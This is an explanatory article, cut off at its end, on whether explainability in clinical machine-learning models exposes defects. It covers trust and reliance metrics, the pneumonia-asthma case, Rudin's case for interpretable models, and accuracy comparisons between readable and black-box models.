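# Explainability in clinical machine learning: whether transparency exposes model defects and whether it slows deployment

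## What it means to explain a clinical model, and how the effect is measured

Explainability in clinical machine learning concerns whether and how people can find out why a clinical model gave a particular output. A clinical model is a machine-learning system whose output informs a patient's diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of past cases, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Even a very accurate model may be a black box, which means that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

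Doctors, developers and regulators disagree about how much explainability matters. Some argue that explanations expose faults that accuracy figures miss, such as a model that responds to a scanner label on an X-ray instead of to the lung. Others argue that careful testing is what protects patients, and that requiring explanations keeps useful tools out of clinics and gives false reassurance about bad ones. They disagree partly because people mean different things by "transparent". Researchers have also measured different things to decide whether an explanation helped.

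### Three clinical models

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label or a score. The Swedish MASAI trial tested one in breast screening. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the usual practice. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each examination first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a model that passes an image through many layers of learned filters. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious findings on the image, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers,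 Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that uses health records to score patients' risk of sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists its inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals used the current version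 by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested that version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The sepsis model reached between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, but with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the flagged visits were false alarms.

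A large language model, which learns from text and answers in text, can propose a diagnosis in conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system with 100 adults before their urgent-care appointments in Boston. Each patient typed out their complaint while a physician watched the chat for safety. AMIE asked questions, listed possible diagnoses and wrote a summary, which went to the patient's clinician along with the transcript. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' charts for the final diagnosis, which was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three entries in 75%.

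### Three meanings of transparency

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can see directly how it works. One example is a score that adds two points for a fever and three for low blood pressure. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such models as constrained in form so that they are useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the field. She thinks no single definition can cover every domain, and places models on a spectrum from fully transparent to lightly constrained.

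A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training, that accounts for a black-box model's output without changing the model. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, distinguishes global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour, from local ones, which concern the output for one patient. Because the method is separate from the model, its explanation can misdescribe the model even when the output is correct for the patient. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on. Interpretable models avoid the risk of a mismatch because their own workings serve as the explanation.

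Documentation is information about how developers built and tested a model. The best-known format is the model card, which describes a model's purpose, its training and test data, and its known limits. A hospital can learn from a model card that nobody tested the model on children, but not why the model gave a particular patient a score of 62.

The Epic sepsis model had some of these properties but not others. Version 1, released in 2018, was a penalised logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum of its inputs. People can read a model of that form, but this one was proprietary, and Rudin counts a proprietary function as a black box however simple it is. Its fact sheet listed the model's accuracy in ranking patients as 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In *External Validation of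 a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) carried out an external validation, a test on patients from places or times not used to build the model. They found an accuracy of 63% across 38,455 hospitalizations in Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. The fact sheet had therefore overstated how well the model would perform on hospitals' own patients.

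Version 2 replaced the weighted sum with a gradient-boosted ensemble, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. This made the model harder to interpret, and the development documentation that Epic makes available to its customers does not change that. Version 2 outperformed version 1 at the four health systems in the 2026 validation, where version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The change in model type cannot explain all of the improvement, because Epic also addressed faults in how it had built version 1, and each site tuned the new model to its own past patients.

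### What appears on the screen

Most clinicians will never inspect a model's internals. What they may see is one of a handful of displays beside the output.

A heat map is a coloured overlay on an image that marks the regions said to have influenced the model's output. Rudin objects that it doesn't show what the model did with those regions, so the maps for two quite different labels can look almost the same.

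A list of influential features serves a similar purpose for health records. Next to a sepsis score, it might show low blood pressure and a fast heart rate, each with a number for its contribution to the score. CHAI warns that such a list is easy to misread. A clinician who sees low blood pressure at the top may conclude that sepsis caused it, when the list shows only that low blood pressure raised the score.

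Some systems show earlier patients with a confirmed diagnosis whom the model treats as similar to the present one, and leave the comparison to the doctor. A language model can write a paragraph justifying its answer in ordinary medical prose. The paragraph may be medically sound even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model arrived at the answer.

Citations are links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports that are supposed to support the answer. CORA, a dermatology assistant built by Chanda, Wies and colleagues and described in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), searches a library of such sources and shows what it finds beside its answer. Unlike a heat map, which is mainly evidence about the model, a citation offers evidence about the disease that a doctor can check without knowing anything about the model.

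### Who uses an explanation, and for what

A developer wants to know what the model has learned so they can repair it before release. An auditor examines it for a hospital or a public body, and a regulator decides whether a company may sell it. A clinician has a few minutes to consider one patient. The patient may want to know why a doctor recommends an operation, and whether to agree to it.

These people are doing two different jobs. One is finding defects, which are systematic faults in the model, and the other is catching a single wrong answer before it harms someone. Rudin makes a similar distinction, naming troubleshooting and high-stakes decisions as the two main reasons for wanting an interpretable or explainable model.

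An example from CHAI shows how different the jobs can be. Researchers applied an explanation tool called ReX to a model that detects brain tumours in scans. The tool highlighted the tumour on one scan and the patient's eyeball on another. The model classified both scans correctly, so a doctor checking the second scan had no error to catch. But the model was using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being a sign of the disease, and it could fail on patients who have one without the other. CHAI reports that flaws of this sort led developers to digitally remove eyes and skulls from brain images before training.

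A missed cancer is not by itself a sign of a systematic fault, because every test misses some cancers. Screening in the MASAI trial missed about one in five, even with AI software.

Evidence about how well explanations serve one job therefore does not establish how well they serve the other. A developer can generate explanations for thousands of images, take time to look for a pattern, and retrain the model. A clinician sees one explanation, has to act on it, and cannot change the model. Sometimes one person does both jobs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, gives physicians three roles: using a tool at the bedside, assessing it before their hospital adopts it, and reporting implausible behaviour to its makers.

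### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

For a long time, studies of how explanations help clinicians at the bedside usually measured trust. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is behaviour, whether a person follows the system's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people can have either without the other. A bank customer may distrust an adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular suggestion.

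How much people say they trust a system is only loosely linked to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who rated a system as more trustworthy followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A survey in which doctors report more trust is therefore weak evidence that they will act differently, and it doesn't show that their decisions will improve.

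Acting better means appropriate reliance, which is following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, often through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a randomised study in which clinicians made both errors when judging videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. They disregarded correct guidance in 16% of cases, and they changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to incorrect ones after seeing the model's output.

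Whether a person can do better than always or never following a model depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might recognise, from random errors. If all the errors are random, scrutiny cannot separate good advice from bad, and the best policy is to always follow the model if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when the errors have some pattern. An explanation can make advice understandable without revealing that pattern, but it has to reveal the pattern to help a clinician catch a mistake.

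### Two rates, and how an average can mislead

Schemmer and colleagues propose measuring appropriate reliance by recording a decision before the advice arrives. The clinician answers alone, sees the model's output, then answers again. Simply counting how often people agree with right advice and disagree with wrong advice, they argue, mixes up judgment and coincidence. A doctor who would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway has not relied on a model that also outputs pneumonia.

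With two possible answers per question, three events can each be right or wrong (the first answer, the advice, the final answer), which gives eight combinations. Four of them start with clinician and model in agreement, and Schemmer and colleagues set those aside. The other four yield two rates:

- The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the clinician switches to the model's answer, out of all cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the model was right. Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance.
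- The resistance rate is the share of cases in which the clinician keeps the original answer, out of all cases where the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong. Their term is relative self-reliance.

Ideally both would be 100%. To see why a study needs both, suppose a clinician and a model judge the same 100 cases. The clinician is wrong and the model right in 20 cases, and the clinician is right and the model wrong in 10. They agree in the other 70, so the advice changes nothing there.

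| | Cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong, model right | 20 | adopts 12 (60%) | adopts 16 (80%) |
| Clinician right, model wrong | 10 | resists 5 (50%) | resists 3 (30%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | | 12 | 16 |
| Right answers abandoned | | 5 | 7 |
| Net gain in right answers | | 7 | 9 |

Explanations raise the net gain from 7 to 9 correct diagnoses, so they will look successful in a study that reports only accuracy. But they also make the clinician worse at catching the model's errors, and the advice changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one for seven patients instead of five.

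The arithmetic is general. Write *a* for the adoption rate and *r* for the resistance rate. Let *W* be the number of cases where only the model is right, and *R* the number where only the clinician is right. Then

$$\text{net gain} = aW - (1-r)R$$

In the example, *a* rises by 20 percentage points and *r* falls by 20. The average improves only because *W* is larger than *R*. When a model is right in most of its disagreements with doctors, anything that makes doctors more likely to follow its advice, including mere persuasiveness, will raise accuracy, whether or not it helps them tell good advice from bad.

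The benefit can also disappear when the model is used elsewhere. If the same model does worse at another hospital, so that *W* is 10 and *R* is 20, and the four rates stay the same, its advice leads to a net loss of 4 right answers without explanations and 6 with them. Even in the original hospital, whether explanations help depends on how the errors affect patients. Explanations there correct four more wrong answers but turn two more right answers wrong, so they make matters worse if losing a correct diagnosis does more than twice as much harm as a correction does good.

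Results have varied across real experiments. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 lay people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with advice from a program, which for half of them highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. On this task, highlighting helped people accept good advice, raising the adoption rate from 29.6% to 38.9%. It did not detectably reduce their resistance to bad advice. The resistance rate was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference well within chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reported results closer to the invented case. Participants whose explanations included examples adopted right advice more often than those who saw only a list of features, and resisted wrong advice less often than those who saw no explanation.

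A single combined score can hide whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, so the explanations did not measurably help them catch errors.

Chanda and colleagues measured the two rates in 46 physicians who made 736 decisions on dermatology questions. Seeing CORA's answers and citations raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 correct ones. They adopted CORA's advice in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and resisted it in 64.6% of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right.

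Few studies of clinicians separate the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Of these, 33 measured performance, usually as plain accuracy, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions. Thirteen split their results by whether the advice was right, and two used agreement with wrong advice as a separate measure of behaviour. In the wider literature, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, but 20 of them recruited lay people or crowd workers rather than clinicians.

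Another weakness is that only two of the 45 clinician studies took place in real clinics; 26 were surveys and 17 took place in simulated laboratories. Most are in effect vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or pictured cases instead of treating patients. Recording clinicians' answers before they see the model's output is also somewhat artificial. In many hospitals the output is on the screen from the start, and a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may defend it harder than one who has not.

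## The case that explanations expose defects accuracy figures hide

Developers usually test a clinical model on patient records kept out of its training. Supporters of explanations argue that a model can do very well on this test and still be dangerous, because the held-out records share whatever was misleading about the training records. Rich Caruana (2017), a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, asked in his talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* whether a hospital could safely use a model that was trained on a million patients and reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on test data. He answered no, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit the model. He was thinking of a project he had worked on in the 1990s.

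### The pneumonia models

The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

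The researchers also tried a method that produces a list of if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, and one said that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that the opposite is true, but the pattern in the records was real. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide which patients to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

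The researchers inferred, without seeing the asthma rule inside the neural networks, that the networks had learned it, since they had been trained on the same kind of data and were better at picking up patterns. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned it, while the 2017 talk has "probably". The team knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs, but they worried about patterns they couldn't see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy is protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could read the weight on asthma and easily change it from negative to zero or positive.

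Nobody in the pneumonia case explained a black box, although the case is often cited as an argument for doing so. People saw the fault in a readable model, and they recognized it because they already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. They could have missed a pattern that contradicted nothing they knew, even in a readable model. The project also gave up the more accurate model, and nobody measured whether that helped or harmed patients.

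### Why test data could not reveal the fault

Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed one of the pneumonia datasets, using 9,847 of its 14,199 patients for training and the other 4,352 for testing. The asthma patients in the test group, like those in the training group, had gone to intensive care and survived. A model that gave them a low risk was therefore right, and its score rose. A larger test set would have confirmed the pattern more firmly, as would external validation at any hospital that also rushed asthma patients to intensive care.

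A model trained on these records estimates the chance that a patient dies *given the care that such patients usually receive*. To decide on admission, a doctor needs the chance that the patient dies *if sent home*. These probabilities may be close for many patients, but they differ greatly for those with asthma, and the records contained little evidence about asthma patients whom doctors had sent home. Collecting that evidence would mean withholding intensive care from some of them, which Caruana regards as unethical. A clinical trial of the finished model might have exposed the problem, but only by harming patients.

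Whether the asthma pattern counts as a defect depends on the model's use. Caruana says the same model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before a hospital uses it for admissions. An insurer wants to know what will happen under existing care, which is what the model predicts. No accuracy figure can show whether a model predicts the right thing for its purpose. Documentation such as a model card could help a little by stating that every outcome in the data reflects the treatment patients received, but it would not identify asthma as the feature to worry about.

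### Reading and editing an additive model

For the reanalysis, Caruana and colleagues used a kind of model that they hoped would match a black box in accuracy and still be readable. It is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so *E[y]* is the predicted probability of death, *p*. The function *g* converts that probability to log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which separate contributions can be added. The constant *β*₀ sets the baseline risk. Each *x<sub>j</sub>* is one fact about the patient, such as age, and *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve showing how much each value of that fact adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Each *f<sub>ij</sub>* does the same for two facts together and is displayed as a coloured grid. Logistic regression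 is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

The training procedure first fits a curve for each feature, then searches for pairs of features that account for the remaining error. In the pneumonia data it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the total to 56 graphs with the 46 for single features. The pair of age and cancer shows why pairs can matter, since risk rose with age among patients without cancer but was highest for the youngest among those with cancer.

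A reader can work out a prediction by hand. A baseline risk of about 10% is −2.2 on the log-odds scale. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient is otherwise average, the total is at least −0.85, a risk of about 30% or more. For a patient under 50 with no fever, age subtracts 0.27 and the risk is about 8%.

The age curve is flat until 50, climbs slowly to 66, and then climbs steeply to about 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86. It falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement, which changes people's activity and health insurance. They attribute the fall after 100 to the small number of patients that old. They cannot be sure of either explanation, because the curves show correlations and can change when researchers add or remove features and retrain the model.

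*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors flatten, smooth or redraw parts of a model's curves. The team used it with a physician to edit the pneumonia model. Predicted risk fell after age 100, which gave the oldest patients about the same risk as people 30 years younger. Physicians feared that this would deny the oldest patients care, so the team raised the end of the curve to the level of slightly younger patients. They also replaced the jump at 86 with a gradual slope from 81 to 87, and set the asthma effect to zero so that asthma patients would receive an average risk.

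GAM Changer also shows how each edit changes accuracy. Raising the curve for the oldest patients affected 28 of the 5,000 sample patients, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two who had survived, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. This small drop illustrates Caruana's argument, because an edit that physicians made for safety counted as a mistake when scored against the old records.

A harmful edit would score much the same as a good one by that measure. Wang and colleagues did not test the edited models on new patients, and a data scientist who tried the tool worried that people could draw any relationship they liked. Some edits also depend on values as much as on medical knowledge. In a model that predicts sepsis in children, a physician raised the risk for very low blood pressure readings because he or she preferred false alarms to missed cases, even though the lowest readings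 were probably measurement errors. Hospitals where most sepsis alerts are already false might not share that preference.

Caruana insists on keeping troublesome features in the model. If developers delete asthma from the data before training, related features such as wheezing can absorb part of its effect, and the pattern becomes harder to see and correct. By reading the graphs, the researchers also found problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also received early care. An odd shape in the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the database's code for a normal or unmeasured value.

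Finding defects this way requires a model small enough to read. Caruana and colleagues built a second GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. They discussed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, and did not try to examine them all. This approach can explain a prediction, but a harmful pattern could easily go unnoticed among the thousands of terms that nobody examines.

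### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop trying to explain black-box models and use interpretable ones from the start.

Rudin starts from the fact that a post hoc explanation only approximates the black box. If it matched perfectly, a hospital could use the explanation instead of the black box. Because it doesn't, it is wrong about some patients, and the doctor cannot tell which. Rudin says that people cannot trust an explanation that is correct 90% of the time, or the model behind it.

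An explanation can also reproduce every output and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simple model could have used race to approximate the scores even if COMPAS did not use it. In the pneumonia data, an explanation could likewise attribute a low score to wheezing when the network had used the patient's asthma history.

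A black box also makes it hard to account for anything the model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A doctor using an opaque risk score has the same problem when a patient looks much sicker than the recorded data suggest. The doctor needs to know which signs the score already includes before deciding how far to adjust it.

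Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. For example, random forests, neural networks and other very different methods often perform about equally well on the same data. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models, so accurate interpretable models should often exist. Rudin presents this as an argument about what is likely, and it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for a particular disease or dataset. Finding one can also be computationally hard.

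She adds that readability can raise accuracy over the course of a project. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting those problems improved the predictions much more.

Rudin proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. She accepts that interpretable models take more expert time to build and that companies find it harder to profit from them. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though she acknowledged that one could exist.

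Her position depends heavily on the claim that a readable model is just as accurate as an opaque one, which would leave a hospital little reason to buy the opaque one. If the readable model is less accurate, using it means some patients will have a diagnosis missed or mistaken that the opaque model would have got right.

### Accuracy on health records

Caruana and colleagues compared five kinds of model on their two problems, with these AUROCs:

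| Model | Form | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | Black box | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | Black box | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

GA2M scored highest on pneumonia and was 0.0002 behind boosted trees on readmission. The comparison leaves out the neural networks that started the argument. Caruana and colleagues say the networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with GA2M. The networks' much larger lead, 0.86 to 0.77, came from the project's other dataset, for which Caruana and colleagues report no GA2M result. They therefore showed that a readable model could roughly match the networks where the networks' advantage was small,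 but left open whether this holds when the advantage is large.

Recent tests on tabular data mostly support Rudin. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) predicted death within a year of a heart transplant, using data from 50,356 patients and testing on the most recent three years. An explainable boosting machine, a modern version of GA2M, scored 0.647 and an ordinary additive model 0.645. The best of the five other models, which included a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees, scored 0.646. But no method predicted these deaths well, and models are more likely to score alike when the data contain little predictive information.

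Pigot and colleagues also converted the black boxes into nomograms, charts on which a doctor adds up points for each feature. They split each model's behaviour into the effects of single features and pairs, then used the patients' actual outcomes to choose and weight the effects. Charts with 22 to 30 terms kept more than 90% of the black boxes' advantage over guessing. When the researchers cut the charts to between 8 and 11 terms, the one made from boosted trees still clearly kept more than 90%. The neural network's probably did too, though the margin of error was too wide to be sure, and the random forest's fell short. Readability did not make the models fairer, since every model, including the additive ones, was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. The researchers found this by comparing accuracy between groups.

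Outside medicine the results are similar. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that explainable boosting had a mean AUROC of 0.9188 across 40 datasets, compared with 0.9174 and 0.9168 for two black-box boosting methods. One of the black boxes was narrowly ahead on the 24 real-world datasets. More compact readable models did worse, by up to 1.4 percentage points. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, reports that the methods designed to produce the smallest models took much longer to train.

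The simplest readable models, however, can be less accurate than boosted trees. In a small test on 2,353 intensive-care stays, *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) reports 0.823 for logistic regression and 0.855 for boosted trees, but the margin of error is too wide to separate them. The gaps are clearer in *FoMoH* (2025), a benchmark that uses MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records from Boston. Logistic regression scored 0.861 for predicting death and boosted trees 0.882. For heart attacks, logistic regression scored 0.572, barely better than guessing, and boosted trees 0.795. The benchmark's baselines did not include an additive model with curves, so these results are evidence against weighted sums more than against interpretable models in general.

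The evidence hardest for Rudin to explain comes from models that read a patient's whole record as a sequence of events instead of a table of summaries. In *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026), the best such model scored 0.963 for predicting death on MIMIC-IV and boosted trees scored 0.882, so an additive model that only matched boosted trees would be far behind. The gap was slightly wider for length of stay (0.839 against 0.748), but small for readmission (0.744 against 0.726) and stroke (0.710 against 0.708). Rudin's claim was about structured data with meaningful features, so she could say that event sequences fall outside it. But hospitals have these sequences, and for predicting death and length of stay they seem to contain useful information that is missing from the tables.

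*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes an intensive-care model for which a priest's visit was a strong predictor of death. Staff call a priest when they already expect a patient to die, so the model scores well by repeating their judgment, and it may fail if visiting habits change. A hospital cannot tell from the accuracy score alone how much of it comes from signs of disease and how much from what staff already knew.

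### Accuracy on medical images

Images are harder for interpretable models to handle, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and there is no feature like age whose effect can be plotted as a curve. Researchers have instead tried to design neural networks that include steps people can understand.

Rudin's own group built prototype networks. During training, the network learns which parts of training images are typical of each class, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. It classifies a new image by measuring how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes and adding up the similarities. Because these comparisons are the actual calculation, they don't have to be reconstructed afterwards. Rudin reports that the networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train. But according to *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable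 and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025), prototypes sometimes don't match what people see in an image, and suitable ones may not exist for some medical tasks.

A concept bottleneck model first estimates findings that a doctor would recognise, such as fluid around the lung, then makes its diagnosis from those findings alone. A radiologist who disagrees about the fluid can correct that value and see the diagnosis change. But the model loses any information in the image that the chosen findings don't cover, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) states that these models are often less accurate than opaque ones as a result. Some developers recover accuracy by adding a side channel that carries extra information past the bottleneck, but part of the diagnosis then no longer depends on findings a person can read. The same paper proposes using an opaque model to train the readable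 one, which narrows the accuracy gap without a side channel.

The findings these interpretable models use are also a problem. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) explains that radiologists have to label them in the training images, which is slow and expensive. Models can learn their own concepts instead, but these often have no clear clinical meaning and may reflect accidental patterns in the data. A concept's value can also carry other information about the image, so that a number labelled "fluid" stands for more than fluid and would mislead a doctor who reads the label.

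Rudin's claim holds up well for tables of clinical features but much less well for images, where interpretable models often lose accuracy or are harder to interpret than they look. The breast-screening software in the MASAI trial is a convolutional neural network, and a hospital that insisted on an interpretable model would have to show that such a model could find as many cancers.

### Replies to the critics

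Giovanni Cinà, a medical AI researcher in Amsterdam, and his colleagues prefer a simple model wherever one will do, but unlike Rudin they also want to keep post hoc explanation methods. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) answers seven criticisms of explainable AI from researchers who would rather rely on tested performance, including Boris Babic, Alex London and Marzyeh Ghassemi.

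They concede that explanation methods can be wrong and that people misread them, often by favouring explanations that confirm what they already believe. They reply that every technology sometimes fails, and that nobody concludes science should abandon significance testing because many scientists misuse p-values. They recommend training users and improving the methods. They also admit that there is no agreed measure of how good an explanation is, and they call for more experiments with users. The comparison with p-values is weaker than it looks, because a statistician can calculate how often a properly used significance test will mislead, but nobody can do that for an explanation without an agreed measure.

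Another criticism is that explanations may help people study a model as a whole but not judge its result for one patient. Cinà and colleagues think this applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot tell whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. But a glucose value in a health record means the same thing to everyone. A doctor who sees that a model relied on glucose and body mass index can ask whether that makes sense for this patient, and can report recurring odd reasons to the developers. Cinà and colleagues also answer the objection that explanations don't suit every user, saying that developers, doctors and regulators need different kinds.

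Critics also say that clinical trials, not explanations, are the way to find out whether a tool works. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but see no need to choose between the two. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. An explanation can show that a model is implausible, as with the asthma rule, before anyone spends money or risks patients on a trial.

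They accept that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate and want to decide case by case. They reject the comparison with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how the drugs work. They point out that medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools, and that only specialists may operate an X-ray machine because it can fail in ways that someone has to control. They think AI needs more oversight than most treatments because it can spread quickly, treat some groups unfairly and fail when its input data change.

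Cinà, Röber and colleagues have become more cautious over time. The 2022 version of their article, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control", while the 2025 version called it "a useful tool". The earlier version also stated that explanations led developers to discard the vast majority of models before testing, but the later one says only that developers *may* discard models this way. Neither version gives a count. Their replies to objections give good reasons to keep working on explanations, but they mostly show that the objections are not decisive, rather than that present methods catch faults.

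### Accountability and the ability to contest a decision

Some arguments for explanations would apply even to a model with no defects. Doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with a model's help, and Abgrall and colleagues set out the concern that nobody can properly take responsibility for advice they don't understand. Patients have a similar problem with consent. If neither they nor their doctor knows why a model recommends an operation, the choice can pass to the software, which Abgrall and colleagues describe as a new form of medical paternalism. They also mention European data-protection law, which some experts read as giving people a right to an explanation they could use to challenge an automated decision.

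A patient or doctor can contest a decision only if they can find something wrong with it. The record might list a disease the patient never had, the model might ignore something important, such as a recent operation, or the model's rule might be unfair. An interpretable model allows all of these challenges because people can see its inputs and how it combines them. A post hoc explanation allows them only if it is faithful to the model. Otherwise, the patient may dispute a reason that played no part in the result.

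Doctors use a formula to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and for years its common versions adjusted the result for the patient's race. Abgrall and colleagues say that this practice widened disparities in the diagnosis of kidney disease among marginalised groups. Because the formula was public, critics could point to the race term, argue about its effects and demand its removal, but doctors had already used the formula for years with the term visible.

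## The case for relying on tested performance instead

Doctors prescribe many treatments that nobody can fully explain, because trials or long experience have shown that patients do better with them. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists think hospitals should judge clinical models the same way. Some argue that requiring explanations would keep good tools from patients or make the tools worse. Others think explanation methods are useless for deciding about one patient but valuable for people looking for faults in a model.

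### London's argument from medical practice

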